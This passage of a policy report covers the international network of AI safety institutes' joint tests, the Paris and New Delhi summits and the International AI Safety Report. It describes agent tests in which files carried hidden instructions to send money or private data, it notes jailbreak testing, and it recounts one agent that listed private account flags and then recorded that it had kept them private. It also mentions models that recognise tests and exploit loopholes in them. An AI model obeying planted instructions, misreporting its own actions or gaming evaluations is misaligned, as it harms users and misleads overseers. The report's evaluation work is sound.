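| Agents: data leaks | June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models, with a fourth as judge | 12 office and customer service tasks |

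### A worked example: one model, three scores

The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly in October and November 2024 and ran the model on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams knew that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. They accepted this because they were testing their own procedures.

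For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems. Singapore still measured an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain.

The gap looks larger as a failure rate. The model failed on 10.1% of the problems in Singapore and 3.6% in the United States, so a reader who saw only these two figures would think the Singaporean team had tested a much worse model.

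The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that two technical choices were the cause. These were the limit on how many tokens (pieces of words) a model could produce, and the parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. For example, a model might correctly calculate that the answer is 42, but the program would record a failure if the limit cut the model off just before it wrote the number, or if the model wrote "42 eggs" and the program accepted only a bare number.

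After the correction, Singapore's accuracy rose to 96.2%. The test itself had caused more than 60% of the failures Singapore first measured. Britain's result remained 1.6 points below the American one, a larger gap than the two institutes' margins of error.

A mistake of this kind lowers a model's score on a maths test, and in a test for dangerous knowledge it would make the model look safer than it is. A model that ran out of tokens halfway through usable instructions for a weapon would appear unable to produce them, and the institute would understate the risk.

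Debugging could not resolve the differences in scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, to catch models that invent answers. With basic instructions, the model scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. It scored 82.7 in the American test, where the team let it reason first and spent more time wording the prompt. None of the teams had made a mistake. The highest score is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of the model, while the lower scores are closer to what a casual user would see. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends reporting how performance varies across prompting strategies, which is sound advice but makes it harder to summarise the results for ministers in a single score.

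Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given the model examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States did not. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

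The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten languages. Another model then rated whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant), and human annotators checked the ratings and overrode those they disagreed with.

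On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 and 14 points.

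The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test needed. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it. A government that relied on such a judge alone would probably overestimate how safe a model is.

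Translation caused a different problem for a prompt in the intellectual property set about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired in 2016. A model that helped with the request had done nothing wrong there, so even an accurate translation of the prompt would not have tested what its designers intended.

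Vij and colleagues used a single run per language and few annotators, and they treat the results as indicative. They name the two models but don't say which got which score.

### Testing agents

In July 2025 the members published a larger exercise on agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as for the multilingual tests. The United States is again missing from the list, although the cybersecurity team used code that CAISI had written.

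Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some of its tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send money or private data. A third group were innocent but risky requests, for instance because two possible recipients had the same name. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could be lost and no real data could leak.

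The agents passed far fewer of these tests than chat models had in the multilingual exercise. The larger, closed model passed about 33% to 57%, depending on the language, and the smaller, open one passed 14% to 35%. Seah and colleagues think this may mean that agents have greater safety problems, but they warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

Agents failed this exercise if they did something dangerous, but also if they refused a harmless request or could not use their tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, even though a more competent agent can be less safe. Canada's annotators noticed that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they handled the Farsi tools badly. The annotators expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as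 they get better at the language.

Translating the tools was harder than translating prompts. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent searches for a customer who is not in the database. In one Hindi task, an agent had no difficulty with the Hindi but translated the names into English, and the task failed.

Grading also became harder. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Judges and annotators often disagreed about agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted the harmful steps already taken as a failure, while some judges passed the agent because it had not finished. The English baseline also differs between chapters, with the closed model's pass rate at 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in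 the French one.

### Sampling settings and broken tasks

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's part in them. The institutes gave two open models, Model E and Model F, puzzles that required breaking into a system or deciphering a file to find a hidden string of text. The models tried each puzzle ten times. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

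Success rates depended most on the choice of benchmark. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles in Intercode and 10.5% in the much harder Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt had no significant overall effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, affected only one model. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F's scores changed little, possibly because other settings kept it from choosing unlikely words. The list of key findings later in the report swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F. South Korea had also varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found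 no significant difference. An institute therefore can't assume that a setting won't affect its results because it made no difference to another model or task.

Technical faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The puzzles could still be solved by other means, and Seah and colleagues note that a more capable model might have done so. But such faults can make a model look less able to hack than it is, and in a security test, underestimating that ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

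### Singapore and South Korea repeat each other's tests

Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, addressed the problem of reproducing results more directly. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that each institute wrote six scenarios and then ran all twelve on its own system. An agent might have to schedule a meeting with another company and share the notes, leaving out a remark that its own side was considering a lawsuit. The institutes were testing whether agents leaked information during ordinary work, so the scenarios included no attacks.

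Each institute ran three models ten times on every scenario. They shared the scoring criteria and used the same model as judge, but they built their testing systems separately. For example, the agent in Singapore's system talked directly with a simulated customer, while the agent in South Korea's had to call a tool to ask the customer anything.

The largest gap was for Model B on the six scenarios written in Singapore. Singapore's institute found that 58.3% of the model's runs were both fully correct and fully safe, while South Korea's found 35.0%. The institutes differed almost entirely on whether the agent did its job correctly. They nearly agreed on leaks, with South Korea counting 59 of the 60 runs as fully safe and Singapore counting all 60.

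For the other five combinations of model and scenario set, the two institutes' results differed by less than five points. That is closer than one might expect from separate systems, but some of the agreement came from differences that cancelled out. On one onboarding task, for example, another of the models was fully correct and safe in 80% of South Korea's runs and in no more than 40% of Singapore's.

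The choice of measure changed the result even more than the choice of institute. Singapore's 60 runs of its own scenarios with Model C produced three valid failure rates. The model missed 13.1% of the applicable safety criteria, missed at least one safety criterion in 45% of the runs, and missed at least one safety or correctness criterion in 76.7% of the runs.

The transcripts also show why graders need to see an agent's actions as well as its report. In one run, an agent handling a refund wrote that it must not reveal the internal flags on the customer's account. It then listed the flags in its reply and recorded that it had kept them private.

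### What sharing requires

Sharing tests of an unreleased model takes much more than the time and goodwill needed to repeat a test on a public one. The developer has to give access before release and trust every institute that receives it. The institutes need secure systems, since a stolen model or a transcript with working attack instructions could do serious harm. They have to agree on the prompts, limits and scoring in advance. They also need permission to publish, because results can expose trade secrets and weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed.

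The network has made the most progress in agreeing on protocols. After the pilot, its members discussed registering an experiment's design before running it. In 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice and met in Seoul during a machine learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and keeping logs for debugging. Differences in these areas had caused the three scores to diverge in 2024. The guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

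Security concerns limit how openly institutes can share their tests. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold details of tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, and published jailbreaks can help attackers. The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are therefore the hardest to share among ten members, and the exercises so far have mostly covered less sensitive subjects.

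### What Britain and the United States could see, and the others could not

The British and American institutes worked together more closely than the network as a whole. In November 2024, the same week the network published its pilot, they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024. Cooperation with both companies continued after the American institute became CAISI, including work on the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

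The American and British institutes worked as a pair to test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, and other members of the network could read what they published. In an exercise with the network, the two institutes tested a public model on school arithmetic. No published report of a network exercise describes access to a model before release, and several of the exercises used open models, which the institutes could test without a company's permission.

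Access was also uneven within the network's own exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines AI evaluations involving African countries, calls Kenya's part in the multilingual tests "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise and the analysis, ran the models on its own platform and built the scoring tools. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter on them. It did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the test.

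That criticism is fair about who made the decisions, but both models were open, so Kenya needed computing power and staff more than permission. Kenya also did more in the agent exercise, where it wrote ten of the fraud tasks, along with their tools, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Its role still shows that, even with a shared protocol, a country that cannot run the test itself has to take the figures on trust.

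### China's counterpart

China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is more of an umbrella organisation than a single government testing agency. It brings together universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its main purposes is to represent China in discussions abroad.

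The association does not belong to the network, whose membership has not changed since 2024, and no Chinese institution took part in the joint exercises. Network members can still test downloadable Chinese models, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. But it did so under its mandate to examine rivals' AI, with no Chinese partner to check the method or dispute the result. Any official exchange on testing between the United States and China has to go through their bilateral talks.

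### Did technical cooperation survive the political split?

There is good evidence that the network survived the dispute in Paris. All ten founding members were still listed in 2026, including the two that had refused to sign the Paris declaration. Their joint tests had progressed from school arithmetic to agents, and they had agreed on common guidance, to which the United States contributed through an earlier NIST document. A forum of technical staff seems to have been easier to keep together than a summit, perhaps because its members could compare test logs without endorsing a view on inclusion or regulation.

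American participation declined. The American institute helped lead the pilot but is not among the listed participants in the multilingual or agent exercises. Politics may not fully explain the decline. Australia's page on the multilingual exercise is dated 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Translating and grading thousands of prompts takes time, so the United States may have stayed out of that exercise before the new administration had any policy on it. Its absence from the larger agent exercise in July, a month after the institute became CAISI, is easier to connect with the change of government, though no published statement gives a reason.

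The only funding the network announced at its founding was for synthetic content, and the joint testing exercises relied on the staff and platforms of whichever institutes could afford them. Singapore therefore did much of the work, and the wealthier members had more say in what the tests measured.

Government AI institutes kept cooperating where the material was public or the findings were about method. The claim that cooperation survived is weakest on access to models. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to American models, which made it harder to close the gap in access between the US institute, CAISI, and most other members of the institutes' international network. The Paris Call of November 2026 still relies on the network, but the network's published joint exercises do not yet include a test of an unreleased model.

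## New Delhi, February 2026: a broad declaration with few safety commitments

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. This time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the main declaration, as did China and Russia. But it contained almost no specific commitments and covered the dangers of frontier AI even less than the Paris statement had.

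### Why India chose "impact"

India called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and was the first developing country to host one in the series. It organised the programme around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or working groups, on subjects ranging from skills to science. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes how earlier summits focused mainly on developing and governing frontier models safely, while India wanted to discuss how countries could use AI in farming, health care, education and government.

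The audience also changed because India let the public in. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, to about 600,000 in the Carnegie India essays. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the government wanted to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The Brookings commentary, written by people who attended, describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

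India justifies its priorities by the practical needs of developing countries, many of which have overstretched health services, uneven schooling and farms exposed to climate shocks. An AI tool that works under those conditions in one country could help in others, but according to Singh and colleagues, many tools never get beyond a successful trial. Governments in these countries need a cheap model that works in the local language more than they need the most capable one.

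India was also concerned about the concentration of power over AI. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Rules written mainly by and for the leading developers could make that concentration permanent. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented India's strategy as one of democratisation, scale and sovereignty, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, thought India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between two powers.

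India also had a commercial motive. It generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data centre capacity. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance's runs for seven years and Adani's until 2035.

### The seven pillars

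The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section for each working group. Most sections describe a benefit or a need and then mention something the group produced.

| Pillar | What the endorsers mention | How they treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | "Take note" |
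| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | "Recognize" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge | "Take note" |
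| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | "Recognize" the first, "take note" of the second |

In diplomatic texts, "take note" usually expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A government that takes note of a charter has not joined it. The declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, making it clear that none of these products places an obligation on endorsers.

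### Security without safety

The pillar on secure and trusted AI has three sentences. In the first, the endorsers call such AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". In the second, they write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The third introduces the Trusted AI Commons.

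The words "safety", "risk", "threshold" and "testing" do not appear in the Declaration. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, frontier models, the AI institutes or the earlier summits. It also does not mention the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. Its closest reference to testing is the word "benchmarks" in the description of the Trusted AI Commons. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration.

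The word "safety" seems to have dropped out during the preparations for the summit. India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in developing countries. In the Declaration, the pillar is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the Trusted AI Commons is probably the AI Safety Commons renamed. The change came before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states on 10 February, differs from the final text only in spelling, minor grammar corrections and the missing list of endorsers.

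As in Paris, then, the omission of severe risks cannot have resulted from anything that happened at the summit itself.

### How many endorsed it

Press reports give different totals for the signatories, partly because countries kept joining and partly because some reports counted organisations as countries. India delayed publication by a day, to 21 February, to collect more signatures. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw then announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

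Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), whose headline counts two organisations, the EU and IFAD, as nations. Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The foreign ministry's list includes all three countries and Colombia, for a total of 90 states and the two organisations. The Carnegie India essays' figure of 92 countries plus the two organisations counts the organisations twice.

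The list includes all the G7 countries and several pairs of rival governments, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Russia had not signed at Bletchley or Seoul. China endorsed the text, but one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation in the summit "almost nonexistent", since it overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

Ninety states endorsed the declaration, a record for the summit series but fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. South Africa, Pakistan, Nigeria and Türkiye are not among them, although Nigeria and Türkiye had signed at Bletchley. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states are on the list, surprisingly few for a declaration about including the developing world. The African Union Commission, which endorsed the Paris Statement, is also absent. The official texts give no reasons for these absences, and some governments may not have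 got round to endorsing.

### The American message

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. It included under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the move from safety to action to impact but wondered whether it was more than cosmetic, since forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance still had an "atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He said public trust required policy frameworks to protect the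 public interest, but that each country should write its own and fit them to particular uses.

Kratsios also told the other delegations that no country could build everything itself, from chips to models, and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant American technology. To help sell it, the United States offered loans through its development and export banks, volunteers through a new Tech Corps, and a programme to combine the products of other countries' leading AI companies with American ones.

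Several people in New Delhi doubted that this amounted to sovereignty. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He sells a competing product, but the American restrictions of June 2026 on foreign access to models made his worry much less theoretical.

### Why the two refusers of Paris endorsed this text

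The wording of the New Delhi Declaration helps explain why the United States endorsed it, since the text avoids most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. The lack of obligations is not enough to explain the endorsement, because the Paris Statement was also voluntary. The declaration omits the words "inclusive" and "diversity" and any mention of the United Nations or information integrity. It includes a commitment to respect "national sovereignty". It still covers energy use, but mainly as a question of efficiency and cost.

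Brookings concludes that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes global governance. That is plausible, but relations with India, the host, probably mattered too. On 20 February the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration in which they promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. The same day India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains. It would have been awkward for the United States to refuse the host's declaration a day later.

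Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with what it said in Paris, where its government complained that the text was unclear on governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text is vaguer on governance than the Paris Statement, and it has one sentence about understanding "potential security aspects". If those complaints had been decisive in 2025, Britain should have refused again. Perhaps it had mainly objected to other passages in the Paris text that it never identified, or perhaps, as many suspected at the time, it did not want to sign without the United States.

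### Two promises from the companies

Companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

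The companies first promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems. The statistics are to be based on anonymised, aggregated data and are due by the next AI summit, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). A company might report what share of requests in each country concern programming, schoolwork or health. A labour ministry could use such figures to see which occupations are changing and plan training courses.

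The companies' other promise is to improve how they test AI systems across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* quotes the plan to build data sets, benchmarks and expertise for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". But the companies will test only some languages, and they can choose the tools, benchmarks and systems. A developer could therefore choose languages in which its model already does well. The Asia Group expects the companies to report their progress through established channels such as the G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework.

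The Seoul companies promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, but the New Delhi promises set no conditions on building or releasing a model. A company could keep them by publishing its usage statistics and testing its model in Hindi and Swahili, and still release the model if it had crossed the company's own danger threshold. The seven foreign companies named above had all signed in Seoul, so on paper they are bound by both sets of promises. None of the 11 companies in New Delhi is Chinese, whereas Zhipu, a Chinese company, had signed in Seoul.

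However, the first New Delhi promise is easier to check than anything in the Seoul text, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has published usage statistics by the next summit. Reviewers have argued for two years about whether the companies' risk thresholds are meaningful.

### Was safety pushed aside?

Stuart Russell, who had called the Paris Statement negligent, was less critical of New Delhi. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any. He wanted countries to turn them into binding law. There is some reason to doubt that this will happen by itself, because several companies have weakened their voluntary promises since Seoul as competition increased.

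Others were harsher. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". That goes somewhat too far, because governments with quite different views of the industry also endorsed it, but the Declaration does not require any company to change anything. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it "made it to the official outcome" in any form he could recognise.

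Defenders of the summit reply that these critics define safety too narrowly. Singh and colleagues argue that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate aim for international cooperation in itself, and that governments need not deal with safety first. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, presents the summit as proof that those countries' priorities can become part of global AI discussions.

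The argument is strongest for languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) points out that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating English tests does not solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test may leave out questions that Indian patients ask. A chatbot that gives a patient in Delhi bad advice about a persistent cough causes harm, whether or not summit participants call it a safety problem.

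Weak safeguards in one language can also endanger people who do not speak it, because an attacker in any country can use a translation program to exploit gaps like those the testing network found in its multilingual exercise. Multilingual testing could therefore serve the priorities of both India and the Bletchley summit if companies tested their safeguards as well as the quality of the answers. The New Delhi commitments let companies decide whether to do so. Bhatia and colleagues warn that the tests could become "a mere box-checking exercise" and want independent evaluators and published results.

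Lack of access to AI is a separate problem from dangerous misuse. Patients may die because their clinic cannot afford a useful diagnostic tool, but giving the clinic the tool does not make a model less able to help someone build a weapon. Researchers from developing countries also treated severe or technical risks as their concern. At the summit, 15 institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to carry out safety research, and India's own working group had asked for shared testing resources. The governments could have included a paragraph on testing without abandoning any of the seven pillars.

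### What ninety signatures are worth

An endorsement is informative when a government might have refused. China could easily have refused to sign the Bletchley Declaration, so its signature showed that it was willing to acknowledge catastrophic risk in public. A government reveals much less by taking note of a voluntary reskilling playbook, because doing so commits it to nothing.

The American endorsement shows what wording Washington could accept in 2026 and that it would still endorse a document alongside China, but it isn't evidence of agreement about frontier AI, because the Declaration avoids the subject. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looks to the UN's Global Dialogue to determine whether the summit's principles become enforceable standards. But the Declaration contains little that anyone could enforce, so the UN's members would have to negotiate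 most of the content from the beginning.

The Declaration did give its working groups' products a wider audience, and some of those products have made progress. By the end of April 2026, 25 countries and organisations had endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, little more than a quarter of the 92 that took note of it. The 25 endorsements are a better measure than the 92 of how many wanted to go beyond general support.

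The Global AI Impact Commons describes each project in a standard format, with its results, its costs and what another country would need to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in Africa, where several countries share India's common law tradition. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped to build the Commons, say that it still needs permanent funding, an institutional home and someone to keep the entries up to date, and that it should include failures. The Trusted AI Commons matters most for safety. OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs summary statement 2026* (2026) lists a contribution to it among the future projects of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries.

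India signed the principles on efficient AI, and its data centres are an early test of them. Their water use may rise from about 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and many are in cities already short of water. Yet as of April, a company could build a data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and there were no penalties for missing the government's energy benchmarks. The companies that promised usage statistics have until the Geneva summit in 2027 to publish them.

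## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Since the Bletchley summit, governments have set up two groups of scientists to describe the evidence on frontier AI, which they may be able to agree on even if they cannot agree on rules. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the summit series. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. The United States distanced itself from both in February 2026.

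### Who writes the Safety Report

After Bletchley, Bengio's team published an interim version of the report for the Seoul summit in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The British government commissioned the work, according to a release on PR Newswire. Its AI institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works.

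According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who produced the second edition, a team of more than 30 people wrote its chapters and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers adopted the comments they found appropriate.

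Government nominees give "technical feedback only", so they can argue that a paragraph overstates a danger but cannot delete it. The report also carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. To back an edition, a government only has to supply a nominee and lend its country's name. The report recommends no policies, so a government can back it without accepting any particular rule.

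### What the two editions conclude

Both editions cover general-purpose AI, and on most severe risks the second is more worried than the first.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) noted that one company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological weapons risk from low to medium. A year later, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The first edition also described AI systems that could handle cyberattack tasks of low and medium complexity. By the second, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. Both editions described it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

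The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The 2025 edition reported that experts' views on whether it would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition added that it had become more common for models to recognise when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass an AI institute's evaluation and still be dangerous once released.

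The International AI Safety Report calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates early may write rules for a danger that never appears, but if it waits for proof, it may not have any until an attack occurs.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to complement the UN panel. It used only evidence published before December 2025, so its assessment that current systems could not escape control predates the incidents of the following summer.

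In one of the report's forewords, India's IT minister, Vaishnaw, praised its treatment of model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments like those the companies made in Seoul. Later that month his government left all three out of the New Delhi Declaration. Ministers evidently find it easier to welcome such measures in a scientific report than to include them in a text that 90 states must endorse.

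### The missing American nominee

The 2025 edition lists advisory panel nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States' was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in their November 2025 update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. By February 2026 the number had fallen to 29, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Its list omits the United States but otherwise names the same countries as the 2025 edition.

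Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer press questions about the decision, and the International AI Safety Report does not explain it. The available evidence fits two explanations. American officials may have objected to the contents, since the administration had been dismissing warnings of catastrophe for a year. They may also have been withdrawing from international projects in general.

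The loss was more political than scientific, since researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. China's government, by contrast, still had a nominee, but no leading Chinese developer reviewed the second edition, although Zhipu had reviewed the first.

### The UN resolution of August 2025

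In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led almost a year of negotiations over the details.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dated 26 August, sets the terms for the UN scientific panel. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone can apply through an open call, and states can nominate candidates. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, balanced by region and gender, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

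The panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and may add thematic briefs.

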